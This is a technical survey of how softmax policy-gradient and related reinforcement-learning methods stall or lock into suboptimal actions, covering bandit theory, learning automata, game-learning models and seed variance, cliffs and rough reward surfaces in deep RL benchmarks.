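# Fragility of policy-gradient learning: how softmax policies get stuck in bad behaviour

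## How a softmax policy learns from reward

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers have used these methods to train simulated robots, video-game players and large language models. A known weakness is that an agent learns very slowly about actions it rarely tries. If one of those actions is the best one, the agent can keep choosing a worse one for a very long time, or forever with some methods.

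The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The chances of each reward and each new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest possible total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Even small cases can be hard, because the agent sees the reward only for the action it took and doesn't learn what the other actions would have earned.

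Most of the theory starts from the simplest case, a Markov decision process with a single state. This is called a bandit, and its actions are called arms. Each arm a has an average reward r(a), and individual rewards may vary around that average. The agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next, so any difficulty in learning must come from the learning rule or from noise in the rewards.

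### The exact gradient

A softmax policy attaches an adjustable number θ(a), the logit, to each action and converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while raising one logit alone by 1 multiplies that action's odds by about 2.7. No action's probability reaches zero while the logits are finite, but this is a weak safeguard because the probability can become arbitrarily small.

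Write r̄ for the policy's average reward, the sum of π(b)r(b) over all arms. A policy-gradient method works out how r̄ responds to a small change in each logit, then moves every logit in the direction that raises r̄. For softmax the calculation is short. A slight increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Weighting each of these changes by the arm's reward and adding them up gives

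∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a)r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b)r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

This gradient is exact because it uses the true average rewards and contains no sampling noise. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the update as θ(a) ← θ(a) + η·π(a)(r(a) − r̄). Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and r(a) − r̄ is the advantage of action a, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's current average. With many states, the update has the same form but is also multiplied by the share of time the policy spends in the state. If the policy rarely visits a state and rarely chooses a good action there, both factors shrink that action's update.

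The advantage pushes good arms up and bad ones down, as it should. But it is multiplied by π(a), so a good arm gets only a small gradient when the policy rarely chooses it. Suppose two arms give rewards of exactly 1.0 and 0.9. If the policy gives them equal probabilities, the average reward is 0.95, the better arm's advantage is 0.05, and its gradient is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the better arm instead has probability 0.01, the average falls to 0.901 and the arm's advantage nearly doubles to 0.099, but its gradient is only 0.01 × 0.099 = 0.00099, about 25 times smaller than before.

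With a step size of 1 and exact gradients, the probability of choosing the better arm takes about 540 updates to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, and then fewer than 70 more to reach 90 percent. Starting from 0.1 percent, it takes a little over 5,000 updates to reach 50 percent, so a starting probability ten times smaller makes the rise take roughly ten times as long. Nearly all of that time is spent on a plateau, where the average reward hardly changes.

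A policy is at a corner when it puts nearly all its probability on one action. Every component of the gradient is then close to zero, because the rare actions have a tiny π(a) and the dominant action's reward is almost equal to the policy's average, which leaves it almost no advantage. This happens whether or not the dominant action is the best one, so the size of the gradient doesn't show whether learning has finished. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the objective to keep the policy away from corners, in order to bound training time. It describes vanishing gradients at bad, nearly deterministic policies as a significant practical problem.

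The gradient can be tiny even when no single action has nearly all the probability. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4, where the policy splits almost all its probability evenly between the two equal ones. If the best action has probability 0.002, the policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the best possible, but the gradient's length is less than 0.003. They use this example to show that any guarantee of the form "a large shortfall implies a large gradient" has to include the best action's probability as a factor.

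With only two arms, the better arm's logit always rises and the worse arm's always falls. Adding a third, still worse arm can break this pattern, an effect that Mei and Osband (2026) call self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Arms worse than the dominant one pull the policy's average reward below the dominant arm's, which gives the dominant arm a positive advantage, so its logit grows along with the best arm's. Each logit's update is scaled by its arm's probability π, which is close to 1 for the dominant arm and close to 0 for the best arm. The best arm's logit can therefore fall further behind the dominant arm's for a while, even though every update follows the true gradient.

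### Learning from draws

Outside of theory the agent does not know r(a). It has only the actions it drew and the rewards it received. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard way to learn from these, a class of rules under the name REINFORCE. For a softmax bandit the rule is: draw an action A from the policy, observe the reward R, and change every logit by

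θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1[A = a] − π(a))·R,

where 1[A = a] equals 1 for the action drawn and 0 for all others. With positive rewards, the logit of the drawn action goes up and the rest go down. This is the sampled gradient. Williams proved that its average over draws points along the exact gradient, and for softmax one line is enough to check it: the rule adds π(a)r(a) on average through the first term and subtracts π(a)r̄ through the second, which leaves π(a)(r(a) − r̄) again.

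The average update can differ greatly from the typical one. In the two-arm example, let the better arm have probability 0.01, with constant rewards and a step size of 1. In 99 draws out of 100, the policy takes the worse arm, receives a reward of 0.9, and lowers the better arm's logit by 0.009. In the remaining draw, it takes the better arm and raises that logit by 0.99. The average change is positive, at 0.00099, only because of this rare, large increase. Even if the probability stayed at 0.01 throughout, about 37 percent of all stretches of 100 draws would contain no such increase. The damping factor therefore reflects how rarely the policy draws the better arm, not the size of the update when it does.

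Subtracting a baseline b from the reward, so that the update uses R − b instead of R, reduces this kind of noise. A common choice is a running average of past rewards. Williams's theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action just drawn, because the extra term averages out to zero. With b = 0.95 in the example, drawing the worse arm now raises the better arm's logit by 0.0005, and drawing the better arm raises it by 0.0495. Both changes are in the right direction, and the average is still 0.00099. A baseline can thus change how readily a run of draws commits the policy to one arm, but the average update to a rare action's logit stays just as small.

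The step size determines how far a single draw can move the policy. Suppose the two arms start at even probabilities with no baseline, and the first draw falls on the worse arm. With η = 0.1, the better arm's probability drops from 50 to just under 48 percent. With η = 5, it drops to 1.1 percent, which puts the policy on the plateau after one draw. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, notes that very small steps make the algorithm more stable but slow its progress. His guarantee requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the smallest gap, a condition he finds disappointing.

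The gap, Δ, is the difference between the average reward of the best action and that of the next best, here 0.1. A smaller gap makes the problem harder, because it takes more draws to tell the arms apart. The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. An agent that stays on the 0.9 arm for 10,000 draws has a regret of 1,000, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of draws, which theorists call linear regret. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so its mistakes become steadily rarer.

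A policy's entropy depends only on its action probabilities, not on the reward it earns. It is minus the sum of π(a) log π(a) over all actions. For two arms, it is 0.69 when the probabilities are even, 0.056 when they are 0.01 and 0.99, and zero when the policy always takes the same action. Low entropy means the policy has nearly stopped exploring, whether or not it has found a good action.

### Natural policy gradient, TRPO and PPO

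Some methods remove the factor π(a). The natural policy gradient, for example, rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each change of the logits alters the policy's probabilities. In a softmax bandit with exact gradients, this cancels the factor, so each logit moves in proportion to its arm's advantage. In the two-arm example, again with η = 1, the difference between the logits then grows by 0.1 per update whatever the current policy. Raising the better arm's probability from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 46 updates, compared with 540 for the ordinary gradient.

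*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a closely related method for large neural networks. TRPO sets a fixed limit on how much each update can change the policy, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because the limit applies to probabilities and not to logits, it allows large logit movements in a corner, where they change the policy very little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor from 2017, replaces the limit with a clipped objective. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes a set bound in the favoured direction, moving the probability further doesn't improve the objective.

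### Slow escape, lock-in and failed runs

People describe a policy-gradient agent as "stuck" in at least three situations. In a slow escape, the policy eventually leaves the suboptimal corner, but only after a very long time. In lock-in, it converges to a suboptimal action and never leaves. In a failed run, the best action is still rare when training stops. The first two describe what the algorithm would do if it ran forever, while the third depends on when training stops.

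In the two-arm example, a slow escape is easy to mistake for lock-in. With exact gradients, the probability of the better arm rises from 1 percent to only about 2.4 percent after 300 updates. A researcher who stops there has a failed run and a nearly flat learning curve, as lock-in would also produce, but the policy would escape after about 240 more updates.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that, in a continuous-time version of the sampled update, the policy converges to the best arm with probability one at every fixed step size, provided no two arms have the same average reward. This rules out permanent lock-in in this model, but it doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The paper's theorem that regret grows only logarithmically requires a small step size.

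*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), which also works in continuous time, shows how long the wait for convergence can be. For a given long training period, Lattimore constructs a bandit on which regret is linear over the whole period unless the step size is of the order of Δ² or smaller. This is consistent with eventual convergence because he fixes the length of training first and then builds a bandit that is hard for that length. Practitioners also have a fixed training budget, so they are in much the same position.

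A method can also lock in without having a slow escape. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient gets out of corners quickly, but with sampled rewards it can lock in after a few unlucky draws. Good experimental results are also weaker evidence against lock-in than they seem. Researchers usually repeat a training run under several seeds, the numbers that fix all its random choices, but an algorithm that locks in on one run out of fifty will get through ten seeds without a failure about 82 percent of the time.

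## Early learning rules that could lock in a mistake, 1960s to 2004

Lock-in is older than policy-gradient methods. In the late 1960s Norman, a mathematical psychologist, and the engineers Shapiro and Narendra independently proposed a learning rule that can settle permanently on the wrong action. Engineers call the rule linear reward-inaction, and they call a program that learns this way a learning automaton. An automaton stores its action probabilities directly instead of computing them from logits. If the action it draws succeeds, that action's probability p rises to p + a(1 − p), so the action gains a fixed share a of the probability that the others held. If the action fails, the probabilities stay the same.

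Suppose the automaton chooses between two arms, A and B, which succeed with probabilities p_A > p_B, and draws A with probability x. With probability x·p_A it draws A and succeeds, which raises x by a(1 − x), where a is the step size. With probability (1 − x)·p_B it draws B and succeeds, which lowers x by a·x. The average change in x is therefore a(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x), which has the same form as the exact gradient of a two-armed softmax policy. This change is positive at every x between 0 and 1, so an automaton that followed the average exactly would always end on the better arm.

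In a real automaton, x depends on which actions it happens to draw. Each success with B multiplies x by 1 − a. No finite number of these steps brings x to zero, but x can shrink so fast that the automaton never draws A again. The corner x = 0 is also absorbing, because an automaton that starts there can only draw B, whose probability is already 1.

### A losing streak that never ends

The chance of drawing B forever is easiest to work out when every draw of B multiplies x by 1 − a. This happens in a variant with graded rewards, where an arm that pays steadily gains the same share each time. Let x start at one half. After n draws of B in a row, x has fallen to ½(1 − a)^n, so the next draw is B again with probability 1 − ½(1 − a)^n. The chance that the streak never ends is the product of all these factors:

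P = Π (1 − ½(1 − a)^n), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

This infinite product is above zero because the amounts subtracted from 1 in its factors have a finite sum, 1/(2a). The product is about 0.3 percent at a = 0.1 and 29 percent at a = 0.5, but only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ at a = 0.01. With a = 0.5, the first few draws largely determine the outcome. About 30 percent of runs open with five draws of B, which leaves x at 1/64, and 97 percent of those runs never draw A at all. The calculation does not involve A's reward, so making A far better would not lower the chance of never drawing it. Later work on policy gradients generalised the argument using a quantity called the committal rate.

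The product counts only the runs that never draw A. Other runs draw A a few times and then lock in on B, so the total probability of locking in on B is higher. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) proved bounds for the original rule, in which only successful draws change anything. With a constant share a, the probability of locking in on B is at least (1 − x)^(1/(a·p_B)), where x is the starting probability of A. If B succeeds half the time and a = 0.1, this lower bound is about one in a million for x = 0.5 and 82 percent for x = 0.01. They also proved that the chance of ending on A always exceeds x, so for x = 0.01 the probability of locking in on B is between 82 and 99 percent.

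Specialists in learning automata knew about the risk and mostly accepted it, because a small step size makes it small. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the rule can converge to the wrong action, but that the user can make this as unlikely as desired by reducing the step size. This kind of guarantee is called ε-optimality, and *On epsilon-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* (2011) describes it as the literature's gold standard for convergence. Under this guarantee, some runs can still fail permanently at any fixed step size.

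Some designers added absorbing corners on purpose. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) recounts how Oommen, in the 1980s, added artificial barriers to an automaton that never settled, to force it to converge. According to the same paper, absorbing automata suit environments that stay the same, while ergodic ones, whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where they start, suit environments that change. An automaton that has locked onto the best action cannot switch if another action later becomes better.

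### Which shrinking steps are safe

A natural remedy is to reduce the share a over time. The automaton may freeze before it reaches any corner if the shares shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and lock-in remains possible if they shrink too slowly. Lamberton and colleagues asked whether any schedule in between makes the rule infallible, meaning that it reaches the better arm with probability one from every start except x = 0.

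The standard theory of noisy learning processes could not answer the question, because it rules out convergence to an unstable equilibrium only if random noise keeps pushing the process away. The corner x = 0 is unstable, since the average update points away from it, but the noise vanishes as x approaches zero because the automaton stops drawing the other arm. Lamberton and colleagues call such a point a "noiseless trap".

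For shares of the form a_n = (C/(n + C))^β, with C positive and β between 0 and 1, they show that the rule is infallible if and only if β = 1 and C ≤ 1/p_B. The threshold on C follows from the product argument. With β = 1, a long streak of draws of B shrinks x roughly like n^(−C·p_B). If C·p_B is greater than 1, the sum of these probabilities is finite, so the streak has a positive chance of lasting forever. If C·p_B is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and the automaton is certain to draw A again. With β below 1, the shares stay larger for longer and x falls faster than any power of n, so lock-in is possible for every C.

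If B succeeds half the time, C = 2 is therefore safe and C = 3 is not. But the automaton has no access to p_B. The choice C = 1, which gives shares of 1/(n + 1), is safe whatever the success rates, because 1/p_B is never less than 1.

In a follow-up, *How fast is the bandit?*, Lamberton and Pagès showed that avoiding lock-in can make learning very slow. With C = 1, the probability remaining on the worse arm shrinks like n^(−(p_A − p_B)). If the gap is 0.1, cutting that probability to a tenth takes ten billion times as many draws. Raising C up to 1/p_B speeds up convergence, but beyond that lock-in becomes possible. Their running example is an investor dividing a fund between two traders, and they remark that traders' daily results are usually close, which is when the safe schedule is slow.

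An infallible rule can still fail within a limited number of draws. In the extreme case where B succeeds on practically every draw, with x starting at one half and shares of 1/(n + 1), about 5.6 percent of runs will not have drawn A in the first 100 draws. About 0.56 percent will not have drawn it in the first 10,000, although all of these runs would find A eventually.

The 2004 paper left open the general condition for infallibility. Lamberton and Pagès supplied one for any schedule of shares that never increases. Their proof also shows that lock-in happens only through the losing streak, because whenever the automaton converges to B, there is some draw after which it never draws A again. They also found that the starting probability affects how likely lock-in is, but if lock-in is possible from one starting probability strictly between 0 and 1, it is possible from all of them.

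*On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009) extended the earlier convergence and lock-in results to rewards that are not independent from one draw to the next. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) analysed versions of the rule that also penalise an arm for failing, and bounded the regret of one of them in the two-armed case. With a penalty, some probability can move back to the other arm when the dominant arm fails, which never happens under the original rule.

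### The same average, a different ending

Economists met the problem in models of how people learn to play games. In a model that Roth and Erev popularised in the 1990s, a player starts with a positive number, called a propensity, for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff, which must be positive, to the propensity of the action taken. Hopkins and Posch proved in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (2003) that a single decision-maker who learns this way has zero probability of converging to a suboptimal action. In games, the model has zero probability of converging to any point that is not a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

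The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a slightly different rule that lacks this guarantee. It rescales the propensities every round so that their total after n rounds is n times a constant C. (A larger C here means smaller steps, the opposite of the C above.) Hopkins and Posch give a game in which one action has a payoff of 2 and the other has a payoff of 1, whatever the opponent does. If C is below 1, Arthur's rule has a positive probability of converging to a point where at least one player takes the worse action.

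The streak calculation explains the difference. In the Roth–Erev model, suppose both propensities start at 1. After n draws of the action that pays 1, the better action's probability is 1/(n + 2). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the streak must end. In Arthur's variant, the better action's probability falls like n^(−1/C), and the sum is finite when C is below 1, so the streak can last forever. The original model avoids this because its steps shrink in proportion to the total payoff received, so each payoff from the worse action slows the later growth of that action's probability.

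Both models have the same corners, and their average updates point in the same direction, so analysing average motion alone could not have predicted that only one would lock in. Hopkins and Posch identify several earlier proofs that reached correct conclusions using theorems that fail at the corners. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) shows that small random deviations in the players' choices can exclude the bad corners at a constant step size, so shrinking steps are not the only protection. It also argues that tying steps to accumulated payoffs makes the model much less widely applicable.

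### Plateaus where the reward is out of reach

In all of these models the agent faces a single situation and can choose any action at any time. With many states, learning can stall even when no action is rare. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this with a line of n states and a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, one action moves the agent right and two move it left. A policy that chooses uniformly among the three actions needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which for n = 50 is more than 10¹⁵. Until the agent reaches the goal, every sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. That is very close to the gradient's true size, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy to improve it.

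Kakade and Langford's second example involves a softmax policy with two states, i and j, and exact gradients with infinitesimally small steps. At first the policy spends 80 percent of its time in i and 20 percent in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less often, which weakens the updates for j. The share of time in j falls to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a period they plot on a scale of ten million time units. They accept that the policy might eventually become good, but they are concerned with what it achieves in a reasonable number of steps. Both examples are therefore about slow escape and failed runs, and neither shows lock-in.

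Agarwal and colleagues later gave a precise example of the first kind of plateau. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, only one of which moves the agent forward, and a reward only at the far end. They proved that if the forward action has probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient's length is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for a long enough chain. At H = 600 this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's expected discounted reward is at least 75 below the best possible. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the objective to leave flat regions also have almost no signal to follow. These results are for exact gradients. An agent learning from samples would almost never reach the reward, so the gradient it estimated would almost always be exactly zero.

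The chain's parameters are the action probabilities themselves, not softmax parameters, so the gradient for an action has no factor π(a), and the forward action can have a probability close to one quarter in every state. The gradient vanishes because a long run of forward moves is improbable, even though each move is not. In a bandit corner, the reward is only one draw away, but the gradient vanishes because the policy rarely makes that draw. The two-state example combines both effects, since a policy that rarely leaves i also rarely reaches j to learn there.

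The two causes call for different remedies. Kakade and Langford propose starting the agent from a wide spread of states, which would place it near the end of the chain often enough to find the reward but would not help with a bandit, which has only one state. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping action probabilities even, helps a bandit policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action, but on the chain, the policy that needs 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal already has the highest possible entropy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods designed to explore unfamiliar states, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

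## Unreliable runs in deep reinforcement learning, from 2016

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of logits with a neural network that computes action probabilities from the agent's observations. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of standard tasks that let researchers run each other's algorithms on the same simulated robots and Atari games. Results often varied widely from one run to the next. Softmax policies stuck in corners could explain some of this variation, but many of the best-documented cases do not involve a softmax policy.

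Most of the simulated robots take continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint. A softmax needs a finite list of actions, so the network usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution instead, from which the agent draws its action. The gradient for the mean has no factor π(a). It follows the slope of the reward near the current action, averaged over the noise. A Gaussian policy can still miss a good action, because an action more than five standard deviations above the mean comes up only about once in 3.5 million draws. It typically gets stuck when the actions between the current one and a better one are worse than both, whereas a softmax policy can neglect a better action even when nothing lies in between. Policy-gradient agents for Atari games, which offer a short list of joystick moves, normally do use softmax.

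### Same settings, different seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed between runs. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing the groups over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

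That p-value should be read with some caution, because there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a division that happens to put the better runs together is likely to look significant. The experiment still shows that an average over five runs can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

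Choices that papers often left unreported mattered as much as the seed. On HalfCheetah, PPO reached an average return (the total reward in an episode) of 2,201 with two hidden layers of 64 units, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the same change cut the average return from 2,790 to 61. Henderson and colleagues found that the larger network's updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the same learning rate produced far larger steps. They also ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, which gave average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

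These tasks have continuous actions, so the damping of rare softmax actions can't be the cause. Oversized steps may plausibly have caused the network-size result, and they can ruin a Gaussian policy as well as a softmax one.

Some low-scoring agents had learned a coherent but poor way of moving. In Swimmer, where the agent should swim forward, Henderson and colleagues saw agents curl up and flail, which earned a return of about 130. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), HalfCheetah agents trained with DDPG flipped onto their backs and wriggled forward. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so softmax is again absent, and the agent usually explores by adding noise to its actions. With every ordinary kind of exploration, the agents quickly settled into the wriggle. When the noise was put into the network's parameters instead, they started the same way but soon found a better gait. The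 other runs failed by the definitions used here, but they ended after a million steps, so nobody knows whether those agents would have escaped later.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, worked out how many runs a fair comparison needs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew smaller random sets of those runs and calculated the median score a paper would have reported from each set. Medians on this benchmark needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were enough.

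It took 25 runs to detect that one algorithm was 25 percent better than another, and 100 runs to detect a 10 percent difference. Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 points between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

Few groups have enough computing power for 100 runs. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, under the standard protocol, already take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. The interquartile mean can hide rare failures, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores. An algorithm that fails on one run in ten could look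 almost as good as one that never fails. Their proposed performance profiles, which plot the whole distribution of scores, would show the difference.

All five algorithms learn to estimate the value of each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They have no softmax policy that could get stuck, so a wide spread between runs is not unique to policy-gradient methods.

### Gradient estimates that barely point uphill

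A policy-gradient agent estimates its gradient from a limited batch of experience, typically about 2,000 pairs of states and actions. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) froze PPO and TRPO agents at various points in training and computed a nearly exact gradient from ten million pairs. They compared this gradient with ordinary estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Humanoid, a difficult walking task, the similarity was low and fell further as training went on. In some cases it was zero or negative.

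The agents kept improving anyway, which is possible because a small component in the right direction adds up over many updates while independent errors partly cancel. Reducing the noise with a learned baseline did help, as agents without one earned almost ten times less reward.

Besides sampling noise, the training objective was a problem. PPO and TRPO maximise a substitute for the true reward, built from data that the previous policy collected. Ilyas and colleagues found that, late in training, steps that raised this substitute often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's steps matched the true reward much better, but PPO's still often pointed towards lower reward.

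More accurate gradients do not always produce better agents either. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) made a similar comparison, also using ten million samples for the reference gradient. On Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the better-performing configurations had less accurate gradient estimates. The paper notes that noise can help an agent escape a shallow local optimum.

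Humanoid and Reacher both have continuous actions, so these measurements provide no direct evidence about softmax corners. Theorists later proved that, in softmax bandits, a run of unlucky samples can make some policies settle permanently on a bad action. Noisy gradients in deep reinforcement learning make a similar failure plausible in games with discrete actions, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test for it.

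### Cliffs beside good policies

Even an accurate gradient describes only policies close to the current one. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted small regions of the surface that expected return forms over the network's parameters, for 27 standard tasks including 12 Atari games. When they followed the gradient away from saved policies, they found "cliffs", where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every task.

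To check that cliffs affect training, the researchers chose 12 saved policies whose gradient pointed towards a cliff and 12 whose gradient did not, and trained each a little further with PPO and with A2C, an older policy-gradient method that has no clipping. In one typical setting, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and long batches, A2C lost 7.0 percent of its reward at the cliffs and gained 4.4 percent elsewhere. PPO lost 0.2 percent at the cliffs and 0.1 percent elsewhere.

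Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, as practitioners had long supposed. But in all eight settings PPO's average reward rose or fell by no more than 0.4 percent, both at cliffs and away from them. PPO may avoid cliffs only because it changes so little, which would also limit how much it improves. The A2C results are firmer evidence, since they show that cliffs on the plots correspond to real losses in reward.

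The most extreme cliffs appeared in CartPole, which has two discrete actions, and in InvertedDoublePendulum, which has continuous ones. Cliffs can therefore form without softmax. Softmax may have more to do with the large flat areas that Sullivan and colleagues found in Atari games with rare rewards, such as Pitfall! and Private Eye. They attribute the flatness to the missing rewards, as in Kakade and Langford's line of states. Tiny softmax probabilities could flatten the surface further, but the plots don't separate the two effects.

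A gradient step is also random because it depends on which batch of data is sampled. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much the choice of batch affects the policy's return. They saved 600 policies from three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3), using 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. From each policy, they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch, and recorded the return after each one.

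For some policies, almost every update left the return unchanged, while for others, up to about 10 percent of updates cut it to less than half its most common value. Two policies with the same average return could differ widely in how often such drops occurred, so an ordinary learning curve would not show which one was fragile.

Rahn and colleagues compared failing and successful walkers that came from a single update to the same policy, and found that they collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until one of them took a false step. In Walker2d the fall ended the episode. In HalfCheetah the agent became stuck in a position that earned little reward, and only sometimes recovered. Such a policy behaves well, but with almost no margin for error, and one small change to its parameters is enough to lose the good behaviour. This differs from both slow escape and being locked in.

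Further tests suggest why the seed has such lasting effects. When Rahn and colleagues blended the parameters of two policies from the same run, the intermediate policies performed well, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. Blends of policies from different runs often failed almost completely. Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, a run's early random choices would determine the family, and later training would mostly refine it.

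They also tried to make policies less fragile. Before accepting an update, their procedure simulates many possible next updates and rejects the proposed one if the worst outcomes have become worse. Forty gradient steps with this procedure led to fewer sudden failures than forty steps of ordinary TD3, but required many extra simulations. *Moments Matter* (2026) also uses the distribution of returns to stabilise training.

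The training method affects the size of the margin. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) added random changes of increasing size to 64 copies of each trained policy to find the size at which the copies failed at the task. Evolution strategies, which improve a policy by averaging over randomly altered copies of it, produced policies that tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those PPO's policies tolerated, depending on the definition of failure. This makes sense because an evolution strategy rewards a policy for how well its altered copies perform.

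Rahn and colleagues mostly studied deterministic policies on continuous tasks, so the softmax mechanism plays no part in their main results. They report similar variation on Atari games, which shows that discrete actions don't prevent it.

### When the surface has no slope

For some control problems, the surface may be so rough that no gradient exists. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Herbert and Gao, traced this to chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in position grows exponentially, by a factor of about e^λ per step, where λ is the system's maximal Lyapunov exponent. A slight change in a policy's parameters has a similar effect on the robot's path. The objective also multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ at each step, so later rewards count for less. The gradient may not exist when the differences grow faster than the discounting shrinks them.

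If e^λ is less than 1/γ, discounting wins and the return changes smoothly with the parameters. If e^λ is greater, Wang and colleagues prove only a weaker bound. Changing the parameters by a small amount δ changes the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where

α = −log γ / λ.

If the exponent α is below 1, the surface can be jagged at every scale, with no ordinary slope. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, α falls below 1 when differences grow by just over 1 percent per step. If they double every ten steps, α is about 0.145. Making a parameter change 1,000 times smaller then reduces the bound on the change in return by a factor of only 2.7.

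The theorem limits how rough the surface can be, but it doesn't prove that every chaotic task reaches that limit. For example, the surface would be flat if every action had the same cost. Wang and colleagues constructed an example that does reach the limit. They also estimated α around randomly initialised policies on three tasks by making small random changes to the parameters and measuring how much the return varied. With γ = 0.9, the estimate was about 0.99 for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, and 0.25 for Hopper.

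The surface is truly fractal only with an infinite time horizon. Real training runs have a finite number of steps, so if the dynamics are smooth, a gradient always exists, but it can be so large and changeable that following it is useless. In a bandit, or any problem with finitely many states, the surface is smooth. On a softmax plateau, the slope is too small for the agent to make progress, whereas on a fractal-like surface it changes direction before the agent can use it.

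The reward surface that Ilyas and colleagues plotted for Humanoid seems to contradict this picture, since it looked jagged with few samples but fairly smooth with many. The surfaces differ because Wang and colleagues switched off the policy's random noise before plotting theirs. Their follow-up, *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), explains how this noise smooths the surface. A Gaussian policy tries many nearby actions, so its expected return is an average over them, which blurs fine detail. The blurring obeys the same equation as heat spreading through a metal bar, with the variance σ² in the role of time. Ripples in the reward fade exponentially as σ² grows, with the finest ripples fading fastest.

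Too little noise leaves the surface jagged, but too much can smooth away the best policy. Wang and colleagues tested four noise levels, with five seeds each, on the task of keeping Hopper upright. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, but failed at 0.005 and at 5.

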